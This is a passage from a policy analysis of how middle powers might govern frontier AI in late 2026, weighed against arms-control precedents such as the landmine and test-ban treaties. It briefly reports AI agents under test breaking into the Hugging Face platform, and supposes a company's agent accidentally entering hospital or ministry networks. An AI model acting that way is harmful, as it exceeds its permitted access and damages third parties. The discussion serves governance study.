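The data have serious gaps. The researchers estimated that they had captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and companies and countries differ in how much they disclose, so China's true share could be well above or below 15 per cent. The figures count hardware by location, so a cluster in the Gulf is counted there even if an American company controls it. They also don't separate training new models from running existing ones. Because the figures predate the construction of 2025 and 2026, a ministry should treat them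 as a rough guide to the ranking, not as current shares.

Counts of models also show that development is concentrated in a few countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which also drew on Epoch AI's data, counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so these numbers probably make frontier development look more widespread than it is.

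A government with a tiny share of computing capacity may still control something that every frontier developer needs, because different countries dominate different stages of chip supply. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones. The Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea the other 8 per cent. Factories have since opened elsewhere, including Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen.

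### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering in New York, a group of leaders without the United States or China published a joint statement. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had initiated it. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

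1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

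News reports differ on how many signed. The Hague Insider headlined its report *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), while The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counts Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries. The published list has 22 names. Twenty-one are from 20 countries, with Finland listed twice for its president and prime minister, and the other is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

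The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that Britain and France were missing at the launch. India, Japan and South Korea were also missing. On the 2025 figures, the founding group therefore hosts less than 10 per cent of recorded computing performance.

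That would defeat a treaty on limits, but the Call doesn't propose limits. It proposes incident reports and testing, which need fewer states to take part, and an institution that governments have yet to design. The Call isn't binding and sets no thresholds.

Interest has grown since. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and experts from interested states are now due to study possible international mechanisms. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates the meeting to 28 October. Attending was a smaller step than signing, and the states that joined had still not accepted any duty.

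Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain's absence from the Call noticeable, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement. He now wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

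### Conditions on market access

A club without frontier developers can still include countries where those developers want to sell. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr base a proposal on this in a Project Syndicate commentary. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. They would also pool money for research institutes, share testing facilities and set up common incident monitoring systems. LaForge and Orr want these countries to have a joint agenda and a set of red lines ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

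Whether a company would comply depends on what the market is worth to it. Suppose a developer earns 20 points of profit a year in the club's countries. If the tests cost it 6 points, it complies. If the tests also delay its releases, and the delay costs it another 15 points in sales lost to a competitor elsewhere, the total of 21 exceeds its profit and it withdraws. A large combined market with one quick test therefore gives states much more influence than several markets with different, slow tests.

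The immediate difficulty is membership. Of the five individual countries named, only South Africa had signed the Call when it was launched. India, Japan and South Korea would bring many of the customers, but none had yet endorsed even a non-binding text.

The condition also has to cover what developers do before a product goes on sale. The July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which helped to prompt the Call, involved agents that OpenAI was still testing, so a rule about products on sale would not have applied to them. The club would have to make safe conduct inside the laboratory a condition of selling anything, which is more intrusive and harder to check from abroad.

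Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that negotiating a worldwide deal takes years, while the European Union and the United States could already hold developers liable by enforcing EU legislation and laws against computer attacks. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he favours prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. His point about hacking laws is good because they apply whether or not a model is on sale. But prosecution comes after an intrusion, and it doesn't give smaller countries access to a model before its release.

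### Control of supplies

A club can also withhold something developers need, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear exports. For frontier AI, the obvious candidates are advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that deals with technology and supply chains and whose members include India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Its purpose is secure supply among partners, so membership does not commit a government to a safety rule for frontier models. The group could add such a rule, but only if the United States wanted it to.

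The American group Pax Silica shows how a supplier can use access to influence which forum other governments choose. Kazakhstan joined it in June and then became a founding member of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, wrote in the newspaper Kommersant that Washington had drafted a warning that states joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning was only a draft, and neither body's rules forbid dual membership. Kazakhstan also signed the Call, as did Singapore and the Emirates. If Washington carried out the threat, governments that now keep several options open might have to choose a side, and a forum meant to include both powers would lose some of its most likely mediators.

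Supply controls can slow a developer that has no other source. They work less well for getting agreement, because a government under pressure has reason to build its own industry, as China is doing. They also cost the supplier sales. The National reports opposition in the Netherlands to a new measure to limit China's access to chips.

Withholding chips is even harder to use as leverage against the United States. Forethought, a research group, has discussed a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying the chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. For a much later stage, the group suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew that access. Without such a mechanism, the suppliers could do little once they had delivered the chips. Several of them also depend on American military protection, so a threat to stop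 deliveries would not be very credible.

### Reputational pressure

Governments can also ask companies directly to make public promises. On 9 November 2026, France published the Paris Call for AI safety and security with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Those five partners had all signed the September statement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong.

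The Paris Call is the best evidence that a small group can reach companies whose home government stays outside, since neither the United States nor China signed, but the evidence is thin. Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The companies that signed may also have already intended to do most of what it asks.

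Britain's King Charles III used the same kind of pressure on 4 December, when he launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but The National notes that the principles are not designed to shape future regulation.

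A company's promise is useful to a ministry if someone can tell when the company breaks it. A commitment to act responsibly doesn't meet that standard, but a commitment to let a named institute test every new model does, because the institute will know if a model arrives late or not at all.

### Retaliation and dependence on American models

Washington could answer a market condition with tariffs. It has already opened Section 301 investigations into digital taxes, and it could describe mandatory tests as another burden on American companies. It could also offer exemptions to governments that dropped the condition. Barrett's problem would then return, because each member would want to take the exemption while the others kept up the pressure. Members would have to agree beforehand on how to respond together and compensate the country that suffered most. The European Union has had a law since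 2023 that allows it to take countermeasures against economic coercion, but a club with members as far apart as Brazil and Japan has nothing similar.

The United States could also cut off other countries' access to the models. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals be blocked from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026), a press release from European AI Forum, which campaigns for European technological autonomy. A ministry's threat to keep a model out of its market is weak if the country's hospitals, banks and cyber defenders rely on that model.

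According to Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies face a dilemma. They can adopt foreign AI systems that another state may restrict, or limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. It proposes that these countries pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice.

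A joint developer would reduce the dependence, but it would take years and could add another competitor to the race the club wanted to restrain. In the meantime, members could keep contracts with more than one supplier and apply the first conditions to products they can do without.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to middle powers' national interests. These overlap more than he suggests. A government that wants warning of an intrusion into its own power grid has a selfish reason to join a notification scheme, and a scheme that serves its members' interests will probably last longer than one that relies on their concern for the world.

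### Open-weight models

Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of their models, which anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run. People in the club's territory can use such a model without anyone selling it there, so a condition on sales may not apply to anyone. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call has the same weakness, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

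A club can still forbid cloud companies to host an untested model and forbid businesses to use it. These bans matter because the largest models need expensive hardware. They would keep honest users away from the model but do little about a criminal group with servers in a country outside the club.

A government can control an open-weight model reliably only before its developer publishes it. An agreement to control these models therefore has to include the states where developers train them, and many of the leading ones are trained in China.

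## What past moves show about success

Governments have several times completed an agreement after other states blocked it, and people still disagree about whether these efforts succeeded. Supporters and critics of the landmine treaty, for example, are both right because they measure different results. Supporters point to the tens of millions of mines that its members have destroyed, while critics point out that Russia, China and the United States never joined.

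### Three measures of success

The easiest result to check is whether negotiators adopted a text. Adoption has a date and often a recorded vote.

Another measure is whether the states indispensable to the agreement's purpose ratified or acceded to it. A treaty with two members can pass this test while one with 150 fails.

The hardest measure of success is whether an agreement led governments to do something they would not otherwise have done. A landmine ban meets this measure when an army destroys mines it wanted to keep, but not when a country that never owned any joins.

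### Two treaties that the General Assembly put to a vote

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of about sixty states that decides by consensus, began negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1994. Two years later the draft still had 1,200 brackets around disputed language, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, then produced a clean text that most delegations could accept. India rejected it, partly because the nuclear powers would not set a date for giving up their weapons, and on 20 August 1996 it stopped the Conference from sending the text to the UN General Assembly.

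The previous December, the UN General Assembly had said it was ready to return to the subject and endorse a treaty, and India had joined in that decision. Australia therefore asked the Assembly to resume its debate and adopt the Geneva text unchanged. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, said a simple majority would be enough and reopening the text could destroy the bargain, according to a United Nations press briefing (1996). The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September, three weeks after India's objection, by 158 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions.

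A reporter asked Butler the next day whether India's opposition left the treaty "dead in the water", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Australia* (1996). India could block the treaty from entering into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. Thirty years later, 179 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them as the United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Seven of these nine voted for the treaty in 1996, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India voted against it and North Korea did not vote.

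Nuclear testing has nevertheless fallen sharply. States carried out about 2,000 tests in the 51 years before the vote, or roughly 39 a year, and fewer than 12 in the thirty years since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty. Butler predicted this pattern in August 1996, when he called a test by a signatory virtually unthinkable but expected states outside the treaty to consider themselves free to test.

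The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by 1992, and France and China finished their last tests in 1996 before the Assembly voted. The treaty's monitoring stations can detect explosions, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. That matters now because President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, maintains that every signatory is complying.

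The Arms Trade Treaty took a similar route in 2013. It requires governments to assess the risks before they export conventional weapons, and forbids a sale if they know that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain other crimes. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that had to decide by consensus. The UN General Assembly had already asked the conference's president to report back as soon as the meeting ended, so supporters could take the text straight to the Assembly. It adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (2013).

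The three states that had blocked the treaty the week before cast the only votes against it, according to RFE/RL. China, Russia and India abstained, according to MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty* (2013). More than 110 states are now parties, including China, which joined in 2020, but not Russia or India. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then told the UN in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

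There is little evidence that the Arms Trade Treaty has reduced harmful arms sales. Britain and France, both parties, continued to supply arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, and campaigners accused them of breaking the treaty. Both governments said they had assessed the risks. The treaty leaves that assessment to the exporting government, which makes a breach hard to prove.

### Two treaties that willing governments wrote themselves

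Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines had no finished text to put to a vote. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had tightened their rules on mines in May 1996, but a ban required consensus, which they could not reach. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of about fifty governments that favoured a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them to negotiate a treaty and return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign it.

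Austria wrote the draft treaty. Governments discussed it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, then negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997. To take part fully in Oslo, a government first had to endorse a declaration in favour of a total ban. If consensus failed, the delegations could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States attended and asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay for some of its obligations. The other delegations refused, so it dropped its proposals and did not join. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, about eleven months after Axworthy's invitation, and 122 states signed in December. The treaty needed only forty ratifications, from any states, to enter into force, which it did in March 1999.

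The Mine Ban Treaty now has 162 parties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and that 157 parties now say they have none. About 60 parties therefore appear to have had no stocks to destroy. Thirty-two parties have cleared all known minefields from their territory.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. In November 2006 the parties to the conventional weapons convention failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them agreed to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 signed it that December. It took effect in August 2010, after 30 ratifications.

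Two concessions helped NATO members join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its definition of cluster munitions leaves out certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, provided each can find a single target and has a self-destruct mechanism and a way to deactivate itself. Parties may also fight alongside allies that have not joined, such as the United States.

In April 2026, the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties, and a further 12 states had signed but not ratified it. Members have destroyed over a million stockpiled cluster munitions, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross statement *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* lists the most recent users as Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all of which were outside the treaty.

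The treaty has not kept cluster munitions out of major wars. They killed or wounded at least 1,063 people in 2025, mostly in Ukraine, and The Straits Times reports new production in nine countries, including China, Israel and Russia. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) records that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States.

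### Six withdrawals since 2025

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. The treaty's presidency warned that the departure could weaken the norm against the weapons (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal*, 2025).

Later that month, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence said that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that these countries needed to be free to choose their military solutions. Finland followed. According to the demining charity MAG, the treaty stopped binding Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, with Finland expected to leave on 10 January 2026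 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only after the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine announced it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and says Ukraine has since acquired, made and used antipersonnel mines, including drone-delivered types.

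Russia's neighbours joined the Mine Ban Treaty when the risk looked smaller. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) lists Lithuania as joining in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Finland in 2012, followed by Poland. All five joined before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They were willing to join without Russia then, but after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's absence from the treaty became their main reason to leave.

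The withdrawals are also some of the best evidence that the treaty had been restraining its members, because governments that had no use for mines, or had expected to ignore the treaty, would not have needed to withdraw. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together these would equal more than a quarter of the number of mines the treaty's members have destroyed.

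### The nuclear weapons ban and ACTA

The states with nuclear weapons had long refused to open talks on abolishing them, and in May 2015 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Austria, Mexico and other supporters of a ban went to the General Assembly. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a negotiating conference, where delegates could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against.

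The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021, after fifty ratifications, and has more than seventy parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Since the treaty was adopted in 2017, China has enlarged its arsenal and Britain has raised the cap on its warhead stockpile. Supporters answer that they wrote the treaty to make nuclear weapons disreputable, which takes decades. That may be so, but the nuclear-armed states have not yet changed their conduct in the way the treaty requires.

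The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) shows how a club can lose its own members' consent. The United States, Japan and their partners wanted stricter enforcement of copyright and trademarks than TRIPS required, and developing countries resisted this at the WTO and WIPO. A smaller group, including the European Union, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Mexico and Morocco, negotiated the agreement between June 2008 and late 2010. They kept the drafts secret until April 2010, but several leaked before then.

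Eight states signed the agreement in October 2011. The European Union and 22 of its members signed the following January, and tens of thousands of people then protested in European cities. Many feared the agreement would lead internet companies to monitor their customers. Its defenders said it would not change European law, but the secrecy had made such assurances hard to believe. The European Parliament rejected it on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan has ratified it.

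### The six cases compared

The table measures time from the start of the move to the adopted text or, for ACTA, to the final negotiated text. Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Case | Block | Move | Time | Vote or signatures | Did the states that matter join? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | India objected in the Conference on Disarmament | Finished text to the General Assembly | 3 weeks | 158–3–5 | No: 9 of the 44 required states are missing | Yes, though several powers had already stopped testing |
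| Landmines, 1996–97 | No consensus for a ban in the conventional weapons convention | New process led by Canada | 11 months | 122 signatures | Many mine-affected states did; Russia, China and the United States did not | Yes among most members; disputed for others |
| Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | No consensus for a ban in the same convention | New process led by Norway | 15 months | 107 states adopted, 94 signed | Many former holders did; the main recent users did not | Yes among members; little sign of it in major wars |
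| Arms trade, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria objected at a UN conference | Finished text to the General Assembly | 5 days | 154–3–23 | Partly: China did; Russia and the United States did not | Little evidence |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Nuclear-armed states refused to negotiate | New conference under the General Assembly | 6 months | 122–1–1 | No | Not among nuclear-armed states |
| ACTA, 2008–12 | Developing countries resisted stricter rules at the WTO and WIPO | Club of like-minded governments | About 2½ years | 31 states and the European Union signed | No: only Japan ratified | No clear effect |

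All six moves produced a text, most of them quickly. In the two quickest, states took a finished treaty, already negotiated over years, to a body that could vote on it. None of the moves brought in all the states that mattered for the agreement's broadest purpose.

### Testing seven conditions

People who recommend a move often say it works under certain conditions. The next table applies seven of these conditions to the six cases. Several entries are judgements that another reader could dispute.

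| Condition | Test ban | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade | Nuclear ban | ACTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A willing majority already existed | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The goal did not depend on the holdouts | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| A small group drafted and paid | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Negotiators fixed the new decision rule first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
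| The object was narrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Most participants and the public saw the process as legitimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Entry-into-force terms did not restore the veto | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changes in conduct correlate most closely with how narrow a treaty's subject is. The test ban, the landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty each forbid something that observers can recognise, and conduct changed most in these three cases. The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of weapons and relies on governments to judge risk, so two governments can reach opposite decisions about the same sale and both claim to comply. The nuclear weapons ban covers a single weapon but would require its owners to give it up altogether, which is a much bigger step than ending tests.

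Agreements also did better when their goals did not depend on the holdouts. A mine-affected country benefits from clearing its own fields, whatever Russia does. By contrast, the nuclear ban cannot abolish weapons whose owners stay outside, and ACTA did not include China, a leading source of counterfeit goods. The test ban is the exception. Its goal did depend on the missing states, but most of them have stopped testing anyway, for other reasons. Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban also showed that a government may come to need the consent of a holdout it could do without a decade earlier.

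A General Assembly vote requires a willing majority, but a free-standing process can start with a smaller group prepared to do the work and add supporters on the way. Norway began its process on cluster munitions with 46 governments. More governments became interested in the landmine ban within weeks of the Ottawa meeting, and in December 1996 the General Assembly called for a ban treaty by 156 votes to none, with 10 abstentions.

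The strongest evidence that the decision rule matters comes from the Arms Trade Treaty. The same three states opposed the same text on 28 March and 2 April 2013. They blocked it on the first date, when adoption required consensus, but were outvoted on the second. The change of rule caused the treaty to be adopted, but it did not bring in Russia or India.

Small drafting groups worked well for landmines and cluster munitions. Austria had a complete draft ready for other governments to amend, while Canada and Norway used their own money and diplomats to keep to a deadline. The ACTA negotiators also had a small group and ample resources, but their agreement failed. They also took longer than the much larger landmine process, so limiting participation did not guarantee speed.

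Legitimacy helps to explain the difference. The organisers of the landmine process published drafts, let campaigners attend the talks, and admitted any government willing to support a ban. The ACTA group chose its members and hid the text from legislators who would later have to approve it. It avoided opposition in Geneva, but the European Parliament rejected the agreement. Most UN members accepted the nuclear ban process, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted it and say the treaty does not bind them.

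The test ban's entry-into-force terms partly undid the Assembly's vote, because they require 44 named states to ratify. Britain, China and Russia had wanted the list so that India, Pakistan and Israel would also be bound. As a result, any of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, much as India blocked it in Geneva by objecting. Butler expected a conference of ratifying states to find a solution if the treaty was still not in force after three years. They have met regularly since 1999 without finding one. The other treaties avoided this problem by requiring a set number of ratifications from any states, although even ACTA's requirement of six proved too high once support collapsed.

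A low threshold also has a drawback. It let the nuclear ban enter into force without any nuclear-armed state. Negotiators who want a limit to bind rivals at the same time may have good reason to name the few states whose consent they need. The mistake in 1996 was to name 44 states, at least one of which had already said it would refuse.

### Whether the landmine treaty changed what outsiders do

Supporters of a treaty can gain something even when a major power refuses to join, if the treaty changes the conduct of states outside it. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty banning landmines had done this. A widely supported rule can make a weapon embarrassing to use, and governments can criticise a state for breaking the rule even if that state never accepted it.

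The best evidence comes from American policy. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow the treaty's main requirements everywhere except on the Korean peninsula, though it had no legal duty to do so. American forces had hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, despite long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

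Most states outside the Mine Ban Treaty also don't produce antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 166 parties and 31 states outside the treaty. One state has since joined and five have withdrawn, so 35 are now outside. Human Rights Watch reports that 15 of them make antipersonnel mines or keep the option to make them, and about 20 do neither. Human Rights Watch names only four governments outside the treaty that used such mines in the latest reporting period: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia.

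These numbers overstate the ban's success, because armies lay mines mostly during wars or along hostile borders, and most of the 35 states were not fighting a war in which they would have wanted mines. States that faced a serious enemy are a better test, and several of them used mines. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine, which had accepted the ban, began using them when it judged its survival was at stake.

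American restraint also proved reversible. Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and Joe Biden restored most of the limits in 2022. Biden then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the second Trump administration removed the limits again. American forces may have scattered mines from the air in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026, according to evidence in Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The evidence concerns antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, but the system involved normally scatters antipersonnel mines with them.

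Some restraint also began before the treaty. Congress stopped American exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, four years before the Ottawa meeting, though the campaign that produced the treaty may have influenced that decision. Commanders also had military reasons to use fewer mines, since mines can injure an army's own soldiers and slow its advance.

One way to separate these causes would be to compare antipersonnel mines, which the treaty bans, with antivehicle mines. If states outside the treaty had cut back equally on both, the treaty would be an unlikely explanation. The case that the treaty had an effect would be much stronger if those states had cut back mainly on antipersonnel mines while facing similar enemies.

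Casualty figures are a poor measure of success because they can rise even after a government stops using mines. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria's share rose by more than half, largely because civilians returned to land that armies had mined earlier.

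The evidence suggests that the Mine Ban Treaty had a modest effect on countries that did not join. It probably made using mines more politically damaging, which mattered when a government had other weapons and faced no urgent threat. It did not stop governments that considered mines important to a war.

### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to establish which of seven conditions matter. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The conditions also overlap. Landmines were a narrow subject, members could benefit without the holdouts, and the drafting group was energetic, so it is impossible to tell which of these contributed most to success. A single new case could overturn the apparent link between narrow subjects and success.

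The famous cases also make moves look more successful than they are. If governments attempt twenty moves and six produce a text, researchers who remember only those six will see a success rate of 100 per cent instead of 30. Two less famous attempts ended without a treaty to vote on. In 1995 rich countries took investment rules to the OECD, where talks on a Multilateral Agreement on Investment collapsed in 1998. In the 2010s, because the Conference on Disarmament was stuck, supporters of a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons used the General Assembly to set up expert groups, but the groups did not get negotiations started.

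Five of the six cases concern weapons, whose effects are unusually visible. A nuclear explosion sends a signal through the ground that distant instruments can record, and a mine leaves fragments and victims. Outsiders could study the possible American use of mines in Iran because people photographed what landed there. Campaigners need such evidence to name a government that breaks a rule.

Developers train and test frontier AI mostly in private. A company can run a dangerous experiment in its own data centre without leaving anything for an outsider to photograph, and its government may know little more. A ban on certain training runs could therefore be as narrow as the landmine treaty but much harder to check. Notification would be easier to check, because an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces that the victim can examine, although they may not show who was running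 the agent.

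## The forums open to frontier AI at the end of 2026

A ministry that wants to negotiate about frontier AI in December 2026 can choose among at least eleven bodies and processes, none of which has yet placed a binding duty on a frontier developer. The table compares these forums. A forum has a hold over developers if it can make a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek disclose, test or delay a model, either through the law of the company's home country or through a promise the company has made.

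| Forum | Members | Mandate | Decision rule | Output so far | Hold over frontier developers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss non-military AI governance | Co-chairs write a summary | First session in Geneva, July 2026 | None | US opposes UN-led governance; China supports it |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence on non-military AI | Experts settle their own text | Yearly reports to the Dialogue | None | US voted against the appointments; China voted for them |
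| UN Security Council | 15 states | Peace and security | Nine votes and no veto | Debates since July 2023 | Could oblige governments to act | Both have vetoes |
| AI summits | Whomever the host invites | Set by each host | Each government chooses whether to sign | Declarations; company promises at Seoul | Voluntary promises | Both take part, but each has declined to sign some texts |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | Develop testing methods | Voluntary cooperation | Joint tests | Members' voluntary agreements with companies | US in, China out |
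| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Set by leaders | Consensus | Code of conduct for developers, 2023 | Voluntary public reports | US in, China out |
| OECD | 38 states | Economic policy | Mutual agreement | AI principles, 2019; reporting framework, 2025 | Voluntary public reports | US in, China out |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Set largely by the presidency | Consensus | AI principles, 2019 | None | Both in |
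| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Meetings of the parties | A finished treaty text | Through parties' domestic law | US signed in 2024; China outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | Civilian AI cooperation | Consensus, then two-thirds | A signed agreement | None so far | China leads; US outside |
| US–China dialogue | Two states | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | Both must agree | Agreed incident channel; one oral understanding | Large but unused | Both in |

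### The UN bodies

Under the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, governments met for the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. A delegation can use a session to find allies for a draft, but another body would have to adopt it.

The forty members of the scientific panel serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Governments do not approve the panel's reports line by line, as they do with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so no single government can weaken the wording. But governments don't have to accept the findings, and the panel cannot require companies to share test results. The panel might help a negotiation most by providing a definition, for example of an AI incident, that came from neither the US nor the Chinese government.

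The dialogue and the panel deal only with non-military AI, which complicates incident notification. If a company's AI agent accidentally gets into a hospital's network, the incident is clearly a subject for the dialogue. If the same agent gets into a defence ministry's network, the ministry may treat the incident as a military matter, even though the company that built the agent is civilian.

The Security Council has authority over governments. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, which is a precedent for ordering governments to control what private actors do. The United States and China can each veto a similar order on AI, so the Council could issue one only if the two agreed. It could then extend their agreement to all other states, but most of those states would have had no part in writing it.

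### Summits and testing institutes

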